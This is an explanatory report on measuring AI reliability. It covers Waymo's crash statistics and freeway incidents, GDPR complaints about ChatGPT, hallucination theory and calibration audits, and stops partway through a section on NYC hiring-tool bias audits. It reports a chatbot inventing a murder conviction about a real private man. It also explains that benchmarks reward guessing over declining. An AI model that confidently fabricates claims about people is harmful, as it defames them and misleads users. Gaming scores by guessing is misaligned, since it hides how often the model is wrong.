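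C(n,0) p⁰(1 − p)ⁿ + C(n,1) p¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n,k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i trials fail. With k = 0, only the first term remains, which gives the formula for a clean run. For large n, the bound is about 4.74/n after one failure, 6.30/n after two and 7.75/n after three. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and the tester then needs about 170 more trials without a failure to bring it back to 1%.

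### The forecast of 2016

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this arithmetic to road deaths, treating each mile as a trial. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the formula for k failures, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

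Showing an improvement can take much longer. Suppose the cars' true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43, but chance alone moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of showing the difference, and that an 80% chance would take 11 billion. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. They concluded that test drives alone could not show that the cars were safe in terms of deaths and injuries before they went on sale.

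*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such models use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters little for the 5-billion-mile figure, which is based on dozens of deaths, and the 275-million-mile figure doesn't depend on the normal distribution. But the objection is right for large improvements. If the cars' death rate is 90% below the human rate, the formula behind the 5-billion-mile figure gives about 31 million miles, although even a record with no deaths would need to cover 275 million.

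### What Waymo's miles support

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND forecast. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the total six months earlier as 170.7 million. Waymo therefore drove about 100 million miles in those six months, while the imaginary fleet of a hundred cars would have covered 11 million. Kalra and Paddock were still right that nobody could collect such evidence before release, since Waymo collected it by running a service.

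Waymo compares its cars with people driving passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The expected numbers in the table are how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Claim | Human baseline | Record | Supported by mid-2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer crashes with any injury | All drivers, same areas | About 183, against 1,024 expected | Yes |
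| Fewer crashes with serious injury or death | All drivers, same areas | About 3, against 58 expected | Yes |
| Fewer insurance claims for injuries | Drivers of newer cars | 90% fewer over 25.3 million miles | Yes |
| Fewer deaths | All drivers, same areas | No separate count | No |
| Fewer crashes than sober, attentive people | Drivers of that kind only | Nobody knows how many miles they drive | No |
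| Fewer crashes on freeways | Freeway drivers | Too few miles | No |

The injury result does not depend on fine details of the method. About 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without that correction, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82% fewer. For serious crashes, the upper bound based on three failures is 0.029 per million miles, less than a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. The count of three may be slightly too low, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

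The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end collisions, the numbers were 88 and 169. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, they were 9 and 13, too close to establish a difference.

Most of this research comes from Waymo. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims to make the comparison with newer cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among all companies' driverless cars with the mix for human drivers. It uses no mileage figures, so it cannot give crash rates, but its results match Waymo's finding that intersection crashes have fallen most. Outsiders can also recalculate Waymo's results, because the company publishes its mileage and its crashes appear in federally required reports.

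Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to test for a difference in deaths, and its published figures support this. They include about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so between zero and three were fatal. The 95% upper bound is 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if none were fatal and 2.86 if all three were. Both bounds are above the rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used.

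That benchmark is somewhat unfair to a driverless fleet, though. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car crashed after 100 miles. A fleet's record uses the per-car rate, and counting human crashes the same way raises the national rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles. A fair benchmark for fatal crashes would probably also be higher than 1.09, and it would have to reflect city streets instead of the whole country.

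Showing that a driverless fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers might not take billions of miles. If the fleet's true rate is 80% below the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it has about a three-in-four chance of driving 435 million miles with at most one death, which would be enough to show that its rate is lower. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo will reach that distance around the middle of 2027.

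### One fault can reach many cars

All these calculations treat failures as independent, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a situation that makes one car fail may well make the next one fail too. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026. Suppose that every such situation makes three cars fail. After n miles without a failure, the bound on the rate of such situations is still 3/n, but the bound on the rate of failures is 9/n. Waymo's confidence intervals do not account for this. The effect on its injury figures is probably small, because most injury crashes happen separately and involve other road users.

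### A failure rate belongs to a mix of roads

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the failure rate of a learned model as a sum over all possible inputs x:

failure rate = Σ wrong(x) × Op(x)

where wrong(x) is 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability that x turns up in use. Op, which they call the operational profile, describes the operating conditions in numbers. Imagine a car that mishandles one road closure in 50. If it meets a closure on one trip in 10,000, it fails on 2 trips in a million. If it moves to roads with a closure on one trip in 500, it fails on 40 in a million.

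Waymo's record on city streets did not predict how its cars would perform on freeways. In late April 2026, a company committee reviewed six cases in which cars had driven past ramp closure signs into freeway work zones, and in May it identified seven more, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026). Waymo stopped freeway service and recalled the software. Every car had the new version by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal road safety regulator. Freeway service began to return at the end of July, as Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

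The closure near Burlingame happened about three months later. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway service in every city that had it. The Burlingame incident involved no collision or injury, so it would not have appeared in the crash statistics even if they had covered freeways. The low injury rate on city streets and the DMV's finding can therefore both be correct.

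Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can "reliably" detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The bound for a clean record could put a number on such a requirement. For closures, only encounters with them count as trials, not miles of open freeway. About 300 varied closures without an error would support a failure rate below 1%. If the fleet met 1,000 closures a month, that rate would still allow up to ten incursions a month, so a regulator might prefer 0.1%, which would take about 3,000 closures without an error.

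### New software and new cities

Waymo pools the miles of all its software releases, arguing that smaller groups would give less certain results. Road safety researchers commonly do this to measure a technology's effect. But pooling doesn't establish that the latest release is safe, because that release has no record when it enters service. If it had no serious crashes, it would need about 14 million miles of its own to show a lower rate than human drivers. The whole fleet would take about four weeks to drive that far at its early 2026 pace. The 275 million miles needed for deaths would take about a year and a half. If Waymo changes its software more often than that, no release will have enough miles of its own to support a claim about deaths.

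Pooling miles across releases can also hide a bad update. Suppose a new release drove 10 million miles with double the previous rate of injury crashes. The pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, and nobody would notice the change without separating the releases. Evidence from before an update still has some value, but engineers must justify relying on it, for example by showing which functions the update left unchanged and by running the new version through recorded situations that the old one handled well.

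The same difficulty arises in a new city. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo reported a statistically significant 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. But average drivers would have had only about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, so even a count of zero would have been weak evidence of greater safety. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta and listed a 100% reduction in serious crashes there. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having no serious crashes over that distance. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten over the distance Waymo drove there, so luck is not a plausible explanation for that result.

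Good results in other cities make a good result in Atlanta more likely if the streets pose similar problems. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison has much snow, so their combined 271.3 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in a northern winter.

### Why the most extreme targets are out of reach

In 1993, long before driverless taxis, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed the limits of testing software on which lives depend, such as flight controls. The usual target for such software is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n bound, showing that the target is met would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates to get the rate for the whole system. Multiplication is valid only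 if the programs fail independently, and demonstrating that to the necessary precision would take as much testing as before.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different calculation. If an assessor initially considers all failure rates equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the probability that the system runs for another s hours without one is t/(t + s). When s = t, this is one half, so a system that has run for a year without a failure has only an even chance of doing so for a second year. Other evidence, such as a careful development process, could not make up the difference between the hours of testing that are feasible and a billion hours.

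The target for road deaths is about 270 times less strict than the one for flight controls, since the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles amounts to about 270 per billion hours at 25 miles per hour. Thousands of taxis can also test it in parallel. Strigini still endorses the RAND argument for cars. In a December 2025 message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, he adds that the argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used".

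Bensalem and colleagues consider ultra-high reliability possible for conventional systems, whose designers work from a specification, but unlikely for learned models. For these, they recommend statistical guarantees about each component and an analysis of how its errors affect the whole system.

### Building around parts that fail

Engineers can reduce the reliability required of any single part. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that learned components have significant error rates and that perception systems built from them will never be perfect. The rest of the system must therefore limit the harm when a component is wrong. For instance, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down until it can.

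An independent safeguard is, in theory, the most powerful of these measures. Suppose a camera system misses one obstacle in 1,000, and a separate radar brake does too. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters. Testers could support each component's rate with about 3,000 encounters, whereas testing the combination directly would take 3 million. But if the radar brake misses 5% of the obstacles that the camera system misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, then both miss the same obstacle once in 20,000 encounters, fifty times as often. This is Butler and Finelli's objection again, and engineers can answer it only with reasons to believe that the two components fail from different causes.

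Restricting where and when a system operates keeps it out of dangerous situations, so it doesn't have to handle them. When Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a permanent remedy (NHTSA 2026). Such limits work only if the system can detect when it has reached them, and the National Academies warn that a detector that relies on learned vision makes errors of its own. Waymo's cars failed in this way when they drove past the signs for closed ramps. In its recall, Waymo added a different kind of safeguard by identifying planned work zones in advance and giving remote staff more scope to help a car that entered one.

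Monitoring catches some of the remaining faults. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing, a fault that Waymo corrected with new software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The National Academies want operators to continually detect new situations, collect data on them and retrain the system. Each round changes the software, so the cars must again drive the mileage needed to assess it.

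A safety case brings these measures together in a structured argument. The developer divides the claim that a system is acceptably safe into smaller claims and supports each with evidence and reasoning. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should cover. Waymo relies on a safety case to decide whether to release new software and uses crash rates as a check afterwards. This is the right order, because the crash data don't exist yet when the company has to decide.

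A safety case's conclusion depends on assumptions as well as measurements, and this is its weakness. The National Academies recommend that a separate team collect its own test data, so that the developers' blind spots don't carry over into the tests. They also acknowledge that nobody can check before deployment whether the unusual situations in a test set resemble those the system will meet. Waymo says every release has to meet its acceptance criteria, so the software its cars used when they returned to freeways in July would have had to meet them too. A safety case is easier to check if it states a maximum failure rate for each hazard, such as incursions per closure encountered, and names the software release and roads it applies to.

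## Chatbots and false statements about people: errors that training makes likely

European data protection law gives each person a claim about their own data. A low average failure rate does not satisfy that claim, though it can be enough for a regulator to accept a driverless fleet. The Austrian privacy group noyb brought two complaints under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that test what the claim means for a chatbot.

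The first complaint, from April 2024, concerns a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT gave for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. According to the complaint, OpenAI told him that it could not prevent such errors. The heise online article *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that OpenAI could block certain prompts but not correct the data. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) adds that OpenAI could not say where the data came from.

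The second complaint, from March 2025, is about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who holds no public office and has never faced a criminal charge. He asked ChatGPT who he was. The output described a man convicted of murdering two sons, aged 7 and 10, and trying to murder a third, and sentenced to 21 years. In the complaint, noyb (2025) points out that the output correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons.

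### What the law demands and what courts have decided

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and whoever processes it must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 adds a right to rectification, which lets people demand the correction of wrong data about themselves. A system that sometimes errs could still meet the "reasonable" standard, but the right to rectification allows much less error because each request concerns one fact about one person.

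noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to fine-tune its model, meaning to train it further until its outputs about Holmen are accurate. OpenAI warns users that output may be wrong because machine learning is probabilistic. noyb reads this as an admission that the model cannot comply with the accuracy principle. It is certainly an admission that the failure rate isn't zero, but whether that breaks the law depends on which steps were reasonable.

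No regulator had answered that question for either complaint by late 2026. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried conciliation in the first case, then decided it did not have sole jurisdiction, and the case reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in January 2025. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it as pending in October 2026. The DPC also took over Holmen's case, which noyb still listed as pending in November.

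Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the fine the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe. PPC Land (2026) reports that the judgment rested almost entirely on a procedural point, and the law firm ADVANT Nctm does not list the accuracy principle among the breaches. The annulment therefore does not settle how accurate a chatbot has to be.

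The accuracy principle applies only to personal data, and it is also unsettled whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data at all. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen suggested that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The output about Holmen gave his full name and read like a news report, so it would probably count as appearing factual.

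Courts have moved faster outside data protection law. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and that Google challenged the ruling. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reports that by October two German courts had treated AI answers as the platform's own speech. Under this approach, courts don't need to determine how the model works, because a publisher is responsible for a false sentence however it was produced.

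In July 2026, a US court refused to dismiss a defamation suit against Google by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). The court has not yet ruled on liability. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses how Starbuck hopes to prove "actual malice", meaning that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That standard fits chatbots badly because Google can know that its model gets some share of answers wrong without knowing that a particular sentence is false, at least until the person concerned complains.

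### Why a language model makes things up

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and a chatbot produces its answers by sampling text according to those probabilities. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge collection of text to produce a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model, often to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) starts from the observation that a model which gives every string some probability will sometimes output a false one, so the useful question is how often this happens.

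Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, answer it by comparing two tasks: producing true statements, and telling true statements from false ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. A tester builds a list that is half true statements and half random errors, and uses the base model to classify them. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then

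error rate of the model's own output ≥ 2 × (share of the list it misclassifies) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own output falls among statements above the threshold and how often real text does. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss simply by scaling those probabilities up or down.

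A person whose birthday never appears in the training text has one true date and 364 false ones. The model has no information that favors any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error and is wrong about the true half of the list. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, as expected, since a date drawn at random is wrong 364 times in 365.

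### The birthday example with numbers

To get an error rate for birthdays in general, we need to know how often a question is about someone who does not appear in the training text. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the text itself. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items seen exactly once so far. If many people appear only once, many others have probably not appeared yet.

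Imagine a billion training sentences that each state one person's birthday. Einstein and other famous people account for most of them, but 200 million concern people who appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. The share of such single mentions, s, is 20%. About 20% of further sentences of this kind would then concern people the training text has never mentioned. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%,

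error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training sentences. For a billion sentences, the second term is 0.55 percentage points and the third is 0.50, so a base model with a δ of zero errs in at least 18.9% of cases. The bound is nearly tight, because some calibrated model achieves 20.0% or less. For 10,000 sentences, however, the third term is about 90 percentage points, and the theorem tells us nothing.

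The dates seen once indicate how many people are missing from the training sentences, though a model may well have memorised those dates themselves. The 18.9% applies only to questions with the same mix of people as the training sentences. The rate would be much lower on a test about famous people and much higher on one about private individuals such as Holmen.

The theorem assumes that every training sentence is true, that the sentences are independent draws from the same source as the later questions, that each fact has only one wording, and that no pattern connects a person with a date. Real text contains errors and many wordings, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate. Patterns lower the rate because they help a model guess correctly about people absent from its training text, as when it infers nationality from a Norwegian name.

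The theorem also does not predict which falsehood a model will produce. A wrong birthday and an invented murder conviction each count as one error, and the theorem does not explain why the model invented a murder story about Holmen rather than an ordinary career. Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If a biography makes ten independent claims and each is false 5% of the time, about 40% of such biographies contain at least one falsehood.

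### Declining to answer

The bound given by Kalai and colleagues makes error unavoidable only for base models. They therefore reject the conclusion, suggested by the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, that chatbots will always invent facts. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound does not rule this out because the program's δ is large, meaning that it does not reproduce the statistics of ordinary text. People who write about a birthday usually state the date, so a base model fitted to their text states one too.

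Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when it doesn't know, but the tests that developers compete on discourage this. Most of them give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for declining. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

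"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns one point, declining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability c of being right has an expected score of c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then has an expected score of −1, so declining is better. One that is 95% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.5.

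Two imaginary models, each given 1,000 questions, show how much the scoring matters.

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 600 / 50 / 350 | 700 / 300 / 0 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 7.7% | 30% |
| Score under the usual rule | 600 | 700 |
| Score with a 50% target (penalty 1) | 550 | 400 |
| Score with a 90% target (penalty 9) | 150 | −2,000 |

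The usual rule ranks the guessing model first, although it produces six times as many false statements. A regulator therefore can't learn from accuracy alone how often a chatbot produces falsehoods. The developer has to report both the error rate and the rate of declined questions, ideally with separate figures for private individuals.

Declining to answer also loses some correct answers. The cautious model leaves 350 questions unanswered, including about 100 that the guessing model got right. The GDPR doesn't require a chatbot to know anyone's birthday, so a company can accept this loss more easily for personal facts than for questions about medicine, for example.

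### What correction can mean

Output filters are the quickest remedy. A filter can stop ChatGPT from answering questions about Schrems's birthday, but a differently worded question may get past it, and a filter broad enough to catch every wording also blocks true statements about him and other people with his name. The filter doesn't change the model, so another product that uses the model without the filter can still produce the wrong date.

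A system with retrieval first searches for documents, then builds its answer from them. After Holmen's question, OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT, and the murder story no longer appeared. heise online reports that noyb attributes the change to this search. However, the theory still applies when a search finds nothing reliable, because the usual scoring still rewards guessing. A search for Holmen's name probably finds reports about his complaint, but most private individuals have little written about them online.

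A chatbot can also give a false answer when its search finds accurate documents. Forrester describes how a system combines true facts about different people or things into a false statement about one of them. In a case recalled by heise online, ChatGPT described a long-serving court reporter as a criminal because it mixed him up with the cases he had covered, an error that could occur even if his articles were entirely accurate.

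Removing personal data from the training text addresses a different problem. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a Dutch complaint about access to personal data. OpenAI explained that its training data has no index by person, so it could search for a specific identifier such as an email address but could not find every passage about the complainant. It offered to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training runs. OpenAI also has a form for requesting the removal of personal data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*, the form will probably limit the damage but not solve the problem.

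Filtering protects people whose real details a model might reproduce. It does little for Holmen, whose invented murder conviction probably appears in no document that OpenAI could delete. Filtering might even make false statements more likely, since by the reasoning of the birthday bound, deleting the true facts about a person leaves the model with only guesses. It helps prevent invented claims only if the system also declines to answer questions about people it has no data on.

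The remaining option is to change the model, as noyb requests. Developers can fine-tune it on correct statements about Holmen or alter selected parameters to change a single fact. Either way, they must check that the correction holds for other wordings and languages and has not made other outputs worse. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. Retraining from scratch is slower and more expensive, and it produces a new base model with its own errors.

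A regulator could at least specify that ChatGPT must never output that Holmen committed a crime. This specification is partial but precise, and testers can check it on a sample of prompts. If 3,000 varied prompts produce no false accusation, the bound for a clean record supports a rate below 0.1%, though not a rate of zero. Somebody must also know about the falsehood before anyone can test for it, and Holmen discovered his only because he asked.

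### Whether a model's confidence is reliable

A system can decline the right questions only if some signal separates what it has learned from what it would invent. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which a model's internal values help predict whether an answer is true, and others that detect hallucinations from inconsistent answers to related questions. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays are a simple example of such inconsistency. Developers can turn a signal into a reliable rule such as "answer only above 90%" only if answers rated at 90% are correct about 90% of the time.

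A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The standard measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 95% confidence, of which 540 are right, and 400 with 70% confidence, of which 300 are right. It is overconfident by 5 points in the first group and underconfident by 5 in the second, so its calibration error is 5 points. But its average confidence is 85% and its overall accuracy is 84%, because the two errors mostly cancel, so testers have to check each level separately.

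A model that is well calibrated after pretraining may not stay that way. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, an older model. It was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less so afterwards. Developers therefore need to test calibration again on the finished system.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, asks how many labelled answers such a test needs. A label here is a finding, from a source outside the model, that an answer is right or wrong. Let ε be the model's error rate, m the number of labels, and L the fastest rate at which the calibration gap can change as confidence changes. The error in the estimate is then roughly

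(Lε/m)^(1/3)

The cube root comes from a compromise over the number of groups. With B groups, averaging within a group hides variation of up to L/B. More groups reduce that error but leave fewer labels in each, so random noise grows as √(εB/m). The two errors are equal when B is (L²m/ε)^(1/3), and substituting this into L/B gives the formula. With 10,000 labels, a 5% error rate and L = 1, the calibration estimate is off by about 1.7 percentage points, while the standard error of the plain error rate is only 0.2 points. Halving the error in the calibration estimate takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for the standard error.

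Solving the formula for m shows that a precision of δ, here the size of the gap to resolve, requires Lε/δ³ labels. The table sets L to 1 and ignores constant factors.

| Error rate | Labels to resolve a gap of 1 percentage point | Labels to resolve a gap as large as the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Wang's summary, "better models are harder to audit", holds for the last column but not the middle one. The last column is usually the relevant one for harmful statements. If a chatbot is right 99% of the time when it states 99.9% confidence, the gap is less than one percentage point, but the chatbot makes ten times as many errors as its stated confidence implies.

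Wang overstates the result by calling it a law that no estimator can beat. The proof assumes that labels are independent, that the gap changes smoothly with confidence, that many answers have a confidence near 1 − ε, and that testers draw questions at random. Its lower and upper bounds also differ by a logarithmic factor. Wang also proves that testers who choose which confidence levels to examine need only about ε/δ² labels. At an error rate of 0.1%, that reduces the million labels in the table to about a thousand. Testers also need fewer labels if a single adjustable number describes all of the miscalibration.

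Wang also proves that no method can measure a model's calibration in the worst case without labels, however often it queries the model. A model could give the same answers with the same confidence in two worlds but be right less often in one of them, and its outputs would not show which world it was in. This is a sound reason not to accept a model's confidence as evidence of its reliability. Wang extends the result to any second model used as a judge, but a judge that has learned the true answers or looks them up in a register supplies labels of a kind, even if imperfect ones.

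The paper's experiments deserve much less weight than its mathematics. In the abstract, 80% of 27 model-test pairs show no significant link between confidence and the size of the calibration gap, but in the body the figure is 89% of 14 pairs. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of pairs. One model is reported to have got every question wrong on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, which suggests a fault in reading its answers. The paper also counts a correlation of −0.50 as non-significant, but the p-value is typical of only three data points, so this result is not evidence that the link is absent.

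On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, Llama-3.1-405B, an older model from Meta, had an average confidence of 96% and was right 84% of the time. Its calibration error was 11.8 points. Wang estimates that a test with this many questions can detect errors as small as about 2.5 points, so testers can easily detect overconfidence of this size. They need a large number of labels only when they want to confirm that a much better model is as reliable as its confidence implies.

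An exam like MMLU also reveals little about a model's calibration on questions about people such as Holmen. If private individuals make up 5% of a random sample of questions, Wang's formula requires twenty times as many labels to measure calibration for them as for the whole sample. With a 5% error rate and a precision of one point, that is a million labels instead of 50,000. Testers can avoid most of the extra labels by sampling questions about private individuals directly, but they still have to find out the truth about each person. Public sources often don't contain it, and collecting it counts as processing personal data under the GDPR.

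## New York City's hiring software law: what a required bias audit shows

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, requires employers that use hiring software to publish a few statistics about it. The city's rules define these statistics by simple formulas, so anyone with the applicant counts can recompute them. The law sets no standard for how accurate or fair the software has to be. The GDPR, by contrast, requires personal data to be accurate but gives no formula for accuracy.

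New York City began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

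An employer with such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The employer doesn't have to offer candidates another way to apply unless a different law requires one, for instance because of a disability. These duties apply only to employers, although most rent their tools from vendors, who train and maintain the models. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

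### What the auditor computes

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the required statistics. If a tool decides who advances, the auditor computes each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. If the tool gives scores, the auditor computes each group's *scoring rate*, the share of its applicants who score above the median score of all applicants. A group's *impact ratio* is its rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. The auditor computes these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

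The federal agencies that enforce job discrimination laws have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 has met the audit duty once it publishes the figure, though it may still be breaking other discrimination laws.

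Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants in one group and 8 of 20 in another. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.8. This is an exact description of what happened to those 120 people. To treat it as evidence of how the tool will select among future applicants, we need an interval. The usual approximation works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

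√((1 − 0.4)/8 + (1 − 0.5)/50) = 0.29

The city requires the audit to report the ratio but not its 95% interval, which here runs from 0.8 × e^(−1.96 × 0.29) to 0.8 × e^(1.96 × 0.29), or from about 0.45 to 1.4. The tool might select the second group at less than half the first group's rate, or at a rate 40% higher. Selecting one more person from the second group would have raised the ratio to 0.9, and selecting one fewer would have lowered it to 0.7. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 0.67 and 0.96, which is enough to show that the groups' selection rates differ but not whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8.

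Chance also systematically lowers the ratios, because every group is compared with whichever group happened to do best. If a tool gives every applicant in ten groups of 20 a 50% chance of selection, the luckiest group will typically have about 13 people selected and the unluckiest about 7. The unluckiest group's impact ratio is then roughly 0.5, even though the tool treats all ten groups alike.

Scoring rates have a different weakness. They count the applicants who score above the median, but few employers use the median as their cutoff. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 500 in each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, and 150 of those 200 people belong to the first group, the second group's impact ratio for interviews is 0.33, although the published audit would still show 1.

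Even a precise impact ratio at the right cut-off leaves out most of what an applicant might want to know. The ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, and it doesn't measure whether those people can do the job. A tool that picks people by lottery has a ratio close to 1 in any large pool, and a tool that selects the less qualified half of every group has a ratio of 1. The required categories also don't include age, disability or pregnancy, so a tool that rejects every applicant over 50 could still have a ratio of 1 in every category the audit covers.

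### Unknown applicants and pooled data

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the ratios and reports how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports, and 83% of them lacked this information for some applicants. To see how much it could matter, they assumed that all x unknown applicants belonged to a single group. If the tool selected s of that group's n known applicants, the group's true selection rate lies between

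s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

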